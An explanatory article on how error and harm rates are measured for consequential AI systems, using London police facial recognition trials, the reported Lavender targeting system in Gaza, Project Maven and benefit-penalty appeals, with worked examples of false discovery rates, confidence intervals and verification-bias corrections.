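# How errors and harms are counted when AI systems take consequential actions

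## What counts as an error, and what counts as a harm, when an AI system acts?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems pick faces out of crowds for the police, propose targets to armies, flag benefit claims as suspect, drive cars and operate other computers. All of them make mistakes, and their operators usually publish some figure for how often. To calculate it, someone must decide which events to count and what to divide them by, and the count includes only events that somebody noticed and recorded. People arguing about whether a system is safe often cite the same record but disagree about these choices. Statisticians and medical researchers developed most of the vocabulary for distinguishing these choices long before such systems existed.

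### Acting alone and acting with approval

A consequential action is an act by an AI system, or by people acting on its output, that can injure, detain, impoverish or otherwise seriously affect someone. Stopping a pension is consequential, while drafting a letter is not. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on pricing the risk of what AI software does, gives a related formal test for whether an action has side effects. An action has them if it changes the probabilities of what happens next in the outside world, compared with the system doing nothing, and the system cannot by itself undo that change freely and at once. By this test, payments, sent emails, database writes and rulings on claims all have side effects, but the system's internal reasoning does not.

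The test is based on reversibility, not the stakes, so it includes many harmless emails. But reversibility is one reason a wrong action is usually worse than a wrong answer, which a chatbot can correct in its next reply. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues that systems should hold back when they are unsure, adds a second difference. A system that acts despite uncertainty typically leaves no record of what it did not know or what it assumed instead, so a later investigator has little to examine.

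Some AI systems act alone, and others produce an output that a person approves before anything happens. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as a matter of degree, from high autonomy, where the system decides and executes by itself, to low autonomy, where it pauses at frequent checkpoints. In many of the best-documented cases of harm, the software puts forward a name or a face, and an officer, a clerk or a soldier approves it and acts on it. In live facial recognition, for example, as the British Transport Police describe it, cameras on a station concourse compare passing faces with a watchlist of people wanted by the police or the courts. The software raises an alert at a possible match, and an officer compares the image with the person and decides whether to speak to them.

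The value of human approval varies a good deal. Inspectors of the British police found that investigators who ran facial recognition on stored images did not always corroborate a possible match before acting on it, according to *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, from the trade news site Biometric Update. With AI agents, which pursue a task through many steps and use tools to act on other computer systems, users may waive approval themselves. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the coding agent made by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models and the paper itself. Newer users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer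 users, so they were still watching. Both groups had "a human in the loop", but they checked the agent in very different ways.

### Errors without harm, and harm without error

An error is a wrong decision. A harm is something bad that happens to someone because of a decision, whether the decision was right or wrong. Each can occur without the other, and London's use of facial recognition has examples of both. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the Metropolitan Police's cameras falsely matched ten people to the watchlist in the year to September 2025. Officers did not stop four of them, so those four matches were errors without harm, unless the scanning itself counts as a harm. Officers spoke to the other six for under five minutes each and arrested none of them.

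Arrest is a narrow measure of harm, though. The force's claim that no false alert has ever led to an arrest could be true and still leave out what happened to Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras wrongly matched on another occasion. Officers held him for 30 minutes. They demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him although he showed them several identity documents, the local news site SW Londoner reported.

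Harm can also follow from a correct decision. The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* describes a man whom officers stopped after an alert, questioned briefly and let go. The police later said that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. By that account the match was correct, so a count of false alerts would not include him, even if one considers the stop a harm. In a graver case, a missile could hit the man a system nominated as a target and also kill the family next door. Or a camera could correctly match a man to a watchlist entry that a clerk should have deleted a month earlier, and police could lock him up even though the software made no error.

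### Four outcomes and two error rates

A yes/no decision can turn out in four ways. The system may flag a case that it should flag (a true positive) or one that it should not (a false positive). It may also miss a case that it should flag (a false negative) or correctly leave one unflagged (a true negative). Sorting decisions into these categories requires a reference standard, meaning the evidence that the assessor treats as the truth. For the London cameras, the reference standard is largely the judgement of the officers on duty.

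In ordinary speech, "error rate" can mean either of two rates. The false positive rate is the number of cases the system wrongly flags divided by the number of cases it should not flag. The false discovery rate divides the same number by the total number of cases the system flags.

Suppose a system screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are true cases. It catches 90% of the true cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

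| | True cases | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The false positive rate is 1%, but the false discovery rate is 9,990 out of 10,890, or 92%. A flagged person is therefore about 8% likely to be a true case, not 99% likely, as someone who hears "1% error" might conclude. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because the system classifies 99.0% of the people it screens correctly, and a system that never flagged anyone would classify 99.9% correctly.

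This can happen even with good software, because true cases are rare. If the same system screened a million people of whom 100,000 were true cases, it would flag 90,000 of them correctly and 9,000 other people wrongly, a false discovery rate of 9%. If p is the share of people who are true cases, s the share of true cases the system catches, and f the false positive rate, the false discovery rate is f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + sp). The false positive rate alone is therefore not enough to determine how likely a flag is to be correct.

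Two British trials of live facial recognition offer an unusually clear real-world comparison. In Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people walked past fixed cameras between October 2025 and March 2026. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests and one false alert. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that the British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026 and got only one alert, which was false.

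The two systems had the same error rate per face, about one in half a million. But all of the rail system's alerts were wrong, compared with at most 0.6% of the Croydon system's, if each Croydon arrest began with an alert (the force's announcement does not give the total number of alerts). The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) called the rail result a "100% fail rate". The police could have said just as accurately that the system was correct for 99.9998% of faces. The error rates per alert probably differ because the rail system had fewer wanted people to find, as the rail force began with a limited watchlist.

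The Metropolitan Police's yearly figures have the same ambiguity. The force reports a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which is per face. SW Londoner reports that the rate of false alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, which can only be per alert. Both figures are correct, though the 2025 rate per alert is more than a thousand times the rate per face. A passer-by who wants to know the odds of being wrongly flagged needs the rate per face, while an officer looking at an alert, or the person the officer is about to stop, needs the rate per alert.

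### Exposure

An error or harm rate is a count divided by exposure, which is the amount of opportunity for harm, measured in units such as decisions, miles or tasks. The right unit depends on the question. Croydon's single false alert can be reported as one in 470,000 passers-by, one in 24 police operations, or one in roughly 100 hours of camera time.

Even the unit being counted can be unclear. The Metropolitan Police's yearly total of three million is a count of faces scanned, so someone who commutes past a camera may be counted many times. The police immediately delete the biometric data of people who don't trigger an alert, which protects privacy but also means that nobody can work out how many different people the total represents.

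The choice of exposure matters more for AI agents, because one task may contain hundreds of actions. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, such as running code or sending a message. Claude classified them, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, while 0.8% appeared irreversible. That is a small share, but it amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample.

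An agent might take 200 steps to tidy a company's customer database and, with the last step, irrecoverably delete the wrong table. Its rate of irreversible error is 0.5% if counted per action and 100% if counted per task, and the number of people affected is the number of customers in the table. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty in its own data. Its sample over-represents work with many steps, and the company could not reconstruct from isolated tool calls how single actions add up to a sequence.

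### Small counts, and counts of zero

One more false alert in Croydon would have doubled the rate, so the published figure needs a margin of error. This is usually a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the same study. For one false alert among 470,000 faces, the interval runs from about 1 in 19 million to about 1 in 84,000, if each face is an independent trial. The rail trial produced only one alert, which was wrong, so the interval for the share of rail alerts that are wrong runs from 2.5% to 100%. That is almost no evidence about how far officers should trust the next alert.

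Small numbers also complicate claims of bias. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, eight of the ten people falsely flagged by the Metropolitan Police's cameras were from black ethnic backgrounds. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The confidence interval around eight out of ten runs from 44% to 97%, so the force is right about significance unless people from those backgrounds made up less than about 44% of the faces scanned.

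When no failures have been observed, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in the next million uses. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. The rule is accurate when n is above about 30. For smaller samples, the equation has to be solved exactly. If none of ten false alerts led to an arrest, for example, the true arrest rate could be as high as 26% on that evidence alone.

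A thousand runs of an agent on one task with one set of instructions are far from independent, so they are closer to a single trial than to a thousand.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool medical studies, recommends asking two questions about any report of zero harms: how thorough were the methods of detection, and how many patients were studied, for how long? The rule of three takes into account only the number of patients. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglary in a city, where having no reported burglaries means something different if 99% of residents report none than if 10% report none and the rest are silent. For this reason, drug regulators' guidance advises against estimating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating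 safety signals* explains.

### Where harms drop out of the count

Between a harm and the published figure, a case can disappear in four places.

Sometimes nobody finds out whether a decision was right. Anthropic, for example, could not tell whether the financial trades that agents ordered through its models ever took place. If people check only some decisions, and those differ from the rest, the measured error rate is distorted, which is called verification bias. Outsiders may also be unable to repeat the checks that an operator did make. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the Metropolitan Police had not released the full evaluation behind the count of one false alert in Croydon.

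Victims can also be reclassified after the event. If an army counts everyone killed in a strike as a fighter, its records will show no civilian deaths and no error by the system that chose the target.

The count also depends on what is treated as the cause of an outcome. The British Transport Police left some arrests made during their facial recognition deployments out of the system's performance data because the arrests did not result directly from an alert. This rule is reasonable, and here it made the system look less useful. But the same rule, applied to harms, would not count an injury caused by an officer or a faulty watchlist as a harm from the system.

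Finally, errors and harms may go uncounted because no record of them exists. The British Transport Police delete alert images within 24 hours, and the government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. If there are two incomplete lists of the same harms, a method called capture-recapture can use their overlap to estimate how many cases are on neither.

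## How is an error rate measured when the system is not certain whom it has identified?

An AI system that searches for militants or wanted people seldom has proof of anyone's identity. It makes an incomplete identification, which is a judgement about who someone is based on partial evidence, such as a blurred face or a phone that has often called certain numbers. An organisation usually measures the error rate of these judgements in four steps. Software turns the evidence about each person into a score. Someone picks a threshold, and the system flags everyone who scores above it. Staff compare a sample of the flags with a reference standard, and the share that fails the comparison is the error rate. Readers can learn very little from the final figure about the choices made in these steps.

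A grave example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used to find targets in Gaza. The main account, +972 Magazine and Local Call's *‘Lavender’* (2024), cites six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. Four of them said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the officers put its accuracy at about 90%.

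The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. They told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. That denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture examined by Human Rights Watch (2024), in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool is Lavender or a closely related system. Nobody outside the army has audited Lavender, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims without access to the system. The 90% figure is therefore the officers' report of an internal check, but they described that check in enough detail to show how an army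 arrives at such a number.

### From evidence to a score

According to the officers, Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 gives examples of what might raise a rating in such a system: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, or moving house often.

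Such clues can lose their value when conditions change. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) observes that people in a devastated territory also change phones and move repeatedly because they are displaced and trying to survive. A habit that distinguished militants from their neighbours in peacetime may no longer do so once most of the neighbourhood has fled.

The training method also makes the error rate harder to measure. Human Rights Watch concluded from the lecture that the tool used "positive unlabeled learning", which trains software on one set of people the army already considers militants and a much larger set of people nobody has classified. There is no set of confirmed civilians, so the developers cannot calculate a false positive rate from the training data alone. They can estimate one if they assume that the known militants resemble the unknown ones, but that assumption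 looks weak here. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and they were the people the army now wanted to find.

A rating of 90 means a 90% chance of being a militant only if about nine in ten people with that rating are militants. Statisticians call this property calibration, and testing for it requires confirmed cases at every level of the scale.

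Much of the evidence concerned phones. The senior officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Other errors involved people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, or who used a device that a militant once owned. The software could correctly trace a phone's history and still misidentify the person holding it.

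### From a score to a flag

Raising the threshold produces fewer false flags but misses more of the people sought, so someone has to decide which error matters more. The officers said the supply of targets influenced that decision in Gaza. According to the senior officer, on days when they ran out of people with high enough ratings, they attacked at a lower threshold, under constant pressure from above to bring more targets. Rehak, a computer scientist who wrote a paper on Lavender with Woodcock, a lawyer, went further in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org. He said the army lowered the threshold to match the aircraft it had available. Their paper relies largely on the same journalists' anonymous sources, so it is more an interpretation of the testimony than a confirmation of it.

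Lowering a threshold usually raises the false discovery rate, because the added people are the ones with weaker evidence against them. Suppose an army checks its list at a high threshold, finds that 10% of the names are wrong, and then lowers the threshold. The figures here are invented:

| | People flagged | Rightly | Wrongly | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
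| Added by lowering it | 17,000 | 11,900 | 5,100 | 30% |
| Whole list afterwards | 37,000 | 29,900 | 7,100 | 19% |

Applying the original 10% error rate to the longer list would give an estimate of 3,700 wrong names instead of 7,100. The officers did not say what threshold applied when the army checked Lavender, but they said the list's length changed constantly and peaked at 37,000.

That peak of 37,000 is large compared with the number of people the army was looking for. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which draws on the same six officers, gives a pre-war American and Israeli estimate of 25,000 to 30,000 members for Hamas's military wing. If 90% of the 37,000 were correct, Lavender had identified 33,300 militants, more than the estimated size of the military wing. Members of Islamic Jihad could make up the difference, or the estimate could have been too low. "Correct"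 may also have meant something broader than belonging to the military wing.

### The sample check

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. The staff found that Lavender had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then gave sweeping approval for its use.

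Drawing the sample at random was sound practice because it gives every marked person the same chance of being checked, so the result does not depend on who complained or which cases looked doubtful. The choice of checker was less sound, since the Guardian reports that Unit 8200 both developed Lavender and judged its accuracy.

The officers did not give the exact size of the sample. If it was 400, 360 of the people checked were correctly marked. The standard error of a proportion p in a sample of n is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, which puts the true share correct between about 87% and 93%. Among 37,000 people, roughly 2,600 to 4,800 would be wrongly marked, with 3,700 as the central estimate. A sample of 200 would widen the range to about 2,200 to 5,200. Chance is therefore a fairly minor source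 of doubt about the 10%, provided the sample represents the full list.

Because the staff sampled only people whom Lavender had marked, the 10% is a false discovery rate, the share of marked people who were marked wrongly. It doesn't measure how many militants the system missed. The false positive rate, the share of civilians who were marked wrongly, would be far lower, at about 0.16%, or 3,700 people out of some 2.3 million residents, nearly all of them civilians. The army could truthfully have said of the same performance that Lavender left 99.8% of civilians unmarked.

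### What the checkers counted as correct

The officers describe the check using two different reference standards. In one passage of the +972 article, the standard is "affiliation with Hamas". In another, the remaining 10% were people who did not belong to Hamas's military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a civil defence worker on its payroll could meet the first standard but not the second.

International law sets another test. According to the IDF's summary, a person is a lawful target if he belongs to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or takes a direct part in hostilities. One officer asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who has left it, counts as an operative. Each answer changes the error rate, even if the software stays the same.

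The definition was apparently loose from the start. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Another source said that when officers defined an operative more broadly, the system flagged many civil defence workers and police officers. If the checkers used the same broad definition, they would have marked these identifications as correct, and the sample would have shown no problem.

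Checkers also make mistakes. Let t be the true share of marked people who are militants, a the share of non-militants whom the checkers wrongly confirm, and b the share of militants whom they wrongly reject. The measured accuracy is then t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a. If checkers wrongly confirm half of the non-militants and reject no militants, a measured accuracy of 90% means a true accuracy of 80%, with 7,400 people wrongly marked. If they confirm no non-militants but reject 5% of the militants, the true accuracy is about 95%, with just under 2,000 people wrongly marked.

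So errors in checking could make Lavender look either better or worse than it was. They seem less likely to have made it look worse if the checkers relied on the same phone records and informants that had produced the score, because someone who checks a name against the evidence that generated it will tend to confirm it. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias, and avoid it by judging a test against evidence that the test did not use.

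### What happened between the flag and the strike

Much of the dispute between the army and the officers is about the next stage. The army says analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The senior officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to make sure the target was a man, and that he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Both statements can be true if directives required a full examination that analysts did not carry out in practice.

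The difference affects the error rate. If analysts caught 80% of the wrong names on a list of 37,000 and approved all of the right ones, 33,300 right names and 740 wrong ones would remain, and the false discovery rate would fall from 10% to about 2%. A check of the target's sex would have removed any women on the list but caught none of the errors involving brothers, sons or namesakes. If the army is right, the 10% is the error rate before analysts review the names, but on the officers' account it was close to the error rate among the strikes' intended targets.

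Even then, it would not be the error rate of the strikes, because the check covered only whether the marked person was a militant. The officers said that the army usually attacked such people at home, and one gave the example of a house containing one Hamas operative and ten civilians. If a hundred strikes on such houses killed everyone inside, and 10% of the targets were wrongly marked, 1,010 of the 1,100 dead (92%) would not be militants. The identification error rate would still be 10%. Two officers said that in the early weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect. The IDF replied that it assesses every strike individually and does not attack when it expects excessive harm to civilians.

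The army also had to estimate how many bystanders were present. According to the +972 article, the officers described software that took the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half of the neighbourhood had left, a house of ten people was counted as five. The estimate could be correct on average but wrong for almost every house, because families leave or stay together, and those who stay take in relatives. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

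The target might also be absent. The officers said that another program, called Where's Daddy?, tracked marked people and sent an alert when they entered their homes. Human Rights Watch considers phone location too imprecise to establish that a particular person is in a particular place. The target could also leave between the alert and the strike. One source described a man whom the system located at home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., he had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families with children were inside. If targets were absent from, say, a fifth of the houses bombed, only 72% of strikes would hit a correctly identified militant (90% of 80%). That fifth is invented, and the army's own checks can't provide a real figure if, as the sources said, the army stopped checking whether strikes on junior suspects had killed them.

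### Searching a database for a face

Testers of face recognition have a much better reference standard, at least in the laboratory, because they usually know whose face is in each photograph. They can therefore measure both false matches and misses and show how each depends on the threshold.

A passport gate compares the traveller's face with the photograph in the passport, which is a one-to-one comparison. A police camera performs a one-to-many search, comparing each face with every entry in a database, and each comparison could produce a false match. If a single comparison has a probability f of matching the wrong person, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a database of N people is 1 − (1 − f)^N. When this chance is small, it is roughly N times f.

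A system that wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million would produce a false match for about 0.1% of the people who are not on a watchlist of 1,000. The share rises to 1% with 10,000 entries and to 63% with a million. With a national database of 12 million, a false match would be almost certain, and keeping false matches at 0.1% of searches would require an error rate of about one in 12 billion per comparison. These figures assume that comparisons are independent, which is not fully true because relatives resemble each other and some algorithms adjust their scores to the database. Even so, the operator of a large database generally needs a stricter threshold, which causes the system to miss more people.

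The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the most widely cited tests of face recognition. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) defines two error rates for one-to-many searches. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return someone above the threshold. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return the right person. Both rates depend on the number of people enrolled and the threshold as well as on the algorithm.

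NIST also distinguishes identification, in which the system uses a threshold, from investigation, in which the threshold is zero. In an investigation, the software returns its closest candidates even if the resemblance is poor. A detective who searches for a man not in the database will still receive a list of the wrong faces and must reject them all. A low false positive rate measured for identification does not show how often investigations produce such lists.

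Evaluators usually fix one error rate and report the other. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports a miss rate of 0.15% for a leading algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, with false positives fixed at 0.1% of searches. Manufacturers report that accuracy has improved since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, reports that its latest entry made over 40% fewer identification errors than its 2025 entry in searches of visa and border photographs. It also claims first place in searches of police mugshots, including one against a database of 12 million identities.

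These figures do not transfer directly to a street. A false positive rate of 0.1% would give about 3,000 false alerts for every three million passers-by, but the Metropolitan Police report about a dozen, probably because they use a far shorter watchlist and a stricter threshold. The laboratory's 0.15% miss rate does not apply either, because a stricter threshold, poor lighting and turned heads all increase misses.

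### False alerts per face and per alert

On the street, nobody knows how many wanted people walk past a facial recognition camera unnoticed. To measure misses, police have to put volunteers on the watchlist and send them past the camera. Forces routinely publish the number of false alerts, divided by either the number of faces scanned or the total number of alerts.

After winning a court case over the cameras, the Metropolitan Police reported 12 false alerts among more than three million faces "last year". That is about 0.0004% of faces, close to the 0.0003% the force reported for the year to September 2025. If the 12 false alerts cover the same period as the published 2025 rate of 0.56% of alerts, the cameras raised about 2,100 alerts in all.

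Even so, the rate per alert has fallen strikingly over the long term. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (2018) cites reports that 98% of the Metropolitan Police's matches and 91% of South Wales Police's were wrong. Better algorithms must account for part of the improvement. A stricter threshold would also lower the rate, as would a watchlist with more people who are likely to pass the camera. We cannot tell from the rate per alert alone how much each contributed.

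The error rate per face can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In June 2026, when the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations, Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) recorded one false alert and no correct ones. Biometric Update reported more than 500,000 faces scanned over the whole trial, from February to July, with still only that one alert. On those two counts, the error rate per face fell by about a third although the cameras raised no further alerts.

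Police figures also depend on what counts as a correct alert. The Metropolitan Police counts an alert as correct when the passer-by is the person on the watchlist, whatever the reason for listing them. Big Brother Watch objected, in response to the force's 2025 report, that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The force's figures are consistent with this, since it made 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, fewer than half of the estimated 2,100 alerts in an overlapping period.

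### Compared with whom?

Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that people also misidentify each other, and that a 10% error rate can't be judged without knowing how people would have done on the same task. Some evidence supports them. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. The vast majority were caused by human error, in which decision-makers missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants. The senior officer who used Lavender made the same argument from experience, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

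Those incidents show that human error is common among strikes that went wrong, but calculating a human error rate would also require data on the strikes that harmed no civilians. A usable baseline requires people and software to judge the same cases, measured against the same reference standard.

Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite images, provides a rare example. In test results that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84% of the time. The training images came disproportionately from deserts, and the software did worse in other terrain. Image recognition has improved considerably, so the 60% figure is not a reliable estimate of Maven's accuracy in 2026, but no newer figure appears to be public.

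It also does not show that Maven got worse over time, although an earlier figure was higher. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report of about 80% accuracy a week into the first combat trials, which began in the Middle East in December 2017. The software was then distinguishing people, vehicles and types of building in video from a single kind of drone. The two tests may have involved different objects, images and definitions of accuracy. Both measured how accurately objects were recognised, and an analyst who correctly recognises a truck still has to find out whose it is.

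A baseline rate also leaves out volume. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* takes its title from a former Israeli chief of staff, who compared target production in Gaza before and after the army introduced a system that nominates buildings. The higher figure comes from a short operation in 2021, but an army that kept up that pace for a year would produce 730 times as many targets. Even if the system halved the human error rate, it would make 365 times as many errors.

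The baseline should also reflect what would have happened without the system. In earlier wars, the officers said, the army reserved strikes on private homes for a few dozen senior commanders, and staff investigated each one by hand. Human analysts had no comparable list of junior militants, so there is no human error rate to compare with Lavender's. Without Lavender, many of the people on its list might not have been selected at all.

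## Why is the error rate wrong when only some decisions are checked?

The officers said the staff who checked Lavender drew their sample at random. But many organisations learn that a decision was wrong only when somebody appeals, complains or sues, and they calculate an error rate from the contested cases. Those cases usually differ from the rest, and this verification bias can make a system look much better or much worse than it is.

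### Who gets checked

Medical researchers know this problem from screening tests. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* gives the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy to check for cancer only if a man's PSA level is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. They learn little about men below the threshold, so most of the cancers the test misses stay out of the data.

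Machine learning researchers call the same difficulty the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded true outcome of a case. Lakkaraju and colleagues studied it in 2017. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions that researchers hope to improve. A court can find out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases him. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child-abuse hotline, where researchers see the outcome only if a screener passes the call on. A call the screener wrongly dismissed looks the same in the data as one she rightly dismissed.

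A benefit penalty is usually checked only if the penalised person appeals. Suppose an agency's software issues 10,000 penalties, 800 people appeal, and a tribunal overturns 400 of the penalties. Nobody has checked the other 9,200, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 4%, if all of those were right, to 96%, if all of them were wrong. If the agency reports that 4% of its penalties were wrong (400 out of 10,000), it is assuming that every unappealed penalty was correct. If a campaigner replies that half were wrong (400 out of 800), they are assuming that unappealed penalties were wrong as often as appealed ones.

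Statisticians call these limits worst-case bounds. If an organisation checks a share c of its decisions and finds that a share r of the checked ones were wrong, the true error rate lies between cr and cr + (1 − c). The width of this range is the unchecked share, 1 − c, no matter how many of the checked decisions were wrong. Here it is 92 percentage points, and it would be the same if the tribunal had upheld every penalty.

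### The Begg and Greenes correction

To get from a range to a single figure, the agency has to assume something about the unchecked cases. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a widely used correction that Begg and Greenes proposed for medical tests. Researchers use the proportion of checked patients who have the disease to estimate how many unchecked patients have it. They do this separately for each combination of test result and other recorded facts that might influence who gets checked. Then they compute the test's accuracy as if they had checked everyone.

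*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, which applies the method to breast cancer diagnosis, gives the formula:

P(T | D, X) = P(T, X) × P(D | T, X, V = 1) / Σ<sub>T</sub> [P(T, X) × P(D | T, X, V = 1)]

The left-hand side is a measure of accuracy, such as the chance that a patient with the disease tests positive. T is the test result, D is whether the patient has the disease, X is the other recorded facts, and V = 1 means that someone checked whether the patient has the disease. The sum in the denominator runs over all possible test results. Only the terms with V = 1 come from the checked patients, while P(T, X) comes from everyone who took the test.

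Suppose 1,000 men take a cancer test. All 100 who test positive have biopsies, and 40 of them have cancer. Of the 900 who test negative, 45 have biopsies for some other reason, and 3 of those have cancer. Among the men with biopsies, the test caught 40 of 43 cancers, or 93%. But if cancer is as common among all 900 men who tested negative as it is among those 45, then 60 of the 900 have cancer, and the test caught only 40 of 100 cancers, or 40%.

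For penalties the arithmetic is simpler, because the software has flagged every case. The agency sorts the penalties by the evidence on file and applies each group's appeal results to the whole group. In this invented breakdown of the 10,000, some penalties rest on wages averaged over several months and the others on weekly payroll records:

| Evidence on file | Penalties | Appealed | Overturned | Share overturned | Estimated wrong |
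|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged wages | 3,000 | 500 | 350 | 70% | 2,100 |
| Weekly payroll records | 7,000 | 300 | 50 | 17% | 1,167 |
| Total | 10,000 | 800 | 400 | 50% | 3,267 |

The corrected error rate is 33%. It is lower than the campaigner's 50% because people with averaged wages appealed more often, and their penalties were more often wrong.

### When the correction fails

The method assumes that, among decisions with the same recorded facts, whether a decision is checked is unrelated to whether it was right. For the agency, this means that among penalties with the same evidence on file, people with wrong penalties appeal as often as people with right ones. That is hard to believe, because a claimant who knows that she reported her wages honestly has more reason to appeal than one who knows that he did not. This would make 33% too high. On the other hand, someone may have received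 a wrong penalty because he never saw the agency's letters, and he will probably miss the appeal deadline too, which would make 33% too low.

Officials can also know things that are not in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a judge in this position and can give only a range of possible values for certain measures of error. To get a single value, the paper assumes that, among cases with the same record, whether a case is checked is unrelated to the truth. It also assumes that every kind of case has some chance of being checked.

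This last requirement is often not met. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often do not work even when the record contains every relevant fact. If every screener on the hotline dismisses a certain kind of call, there are no checked calls of that kind from which to estimate how the dismissed ones turned out.

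A corrected estimate can also depend on very few cases. In the cancer example, the estimate of 40% depends on three men who tested negative but whose biopsies found cancer. If the biopsies had found two such men, the estimate would have been 50%, and if they had found none, it would have been 100%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* concludes from simulations that the corrections are inadequate when there are few such missed cases.

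### What 300 random checks add

The agency could avoid the assumption by checking some unappealed penalties itself. Suppose it draws 300 of the 9,200 at random, investigates each one fully and finds that 60, or 20%, were wrong. That implies about 1,840 wrong penalties among the 9,200. Adding the 400 that the tribunal overturned gives about 2,240 wrong penalties out of 10,000, or about 22%.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 27%. The 300 checks therefore narrowed the range from 92 points to less than ten, without requiring a theory of why people appeal. They also show that the correction was too high, since it implied that 31% of the unappealed penalties were wrong.

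The 22% is a false discovery rate, which covers only flagged claims. Finding out how much fraud the software missed would require a second random sample, drawn from the claims it did not flag.

### Michigan: 93%, 85% and 44%

Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reviewed every unappealed case. Its computer system, MiDAS, began issuing fraud findings in 2013 based on discrepancies in reported earnings, hours worked and other information, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. From October 2013 to August 2015, it decided many cases with no human involvement.

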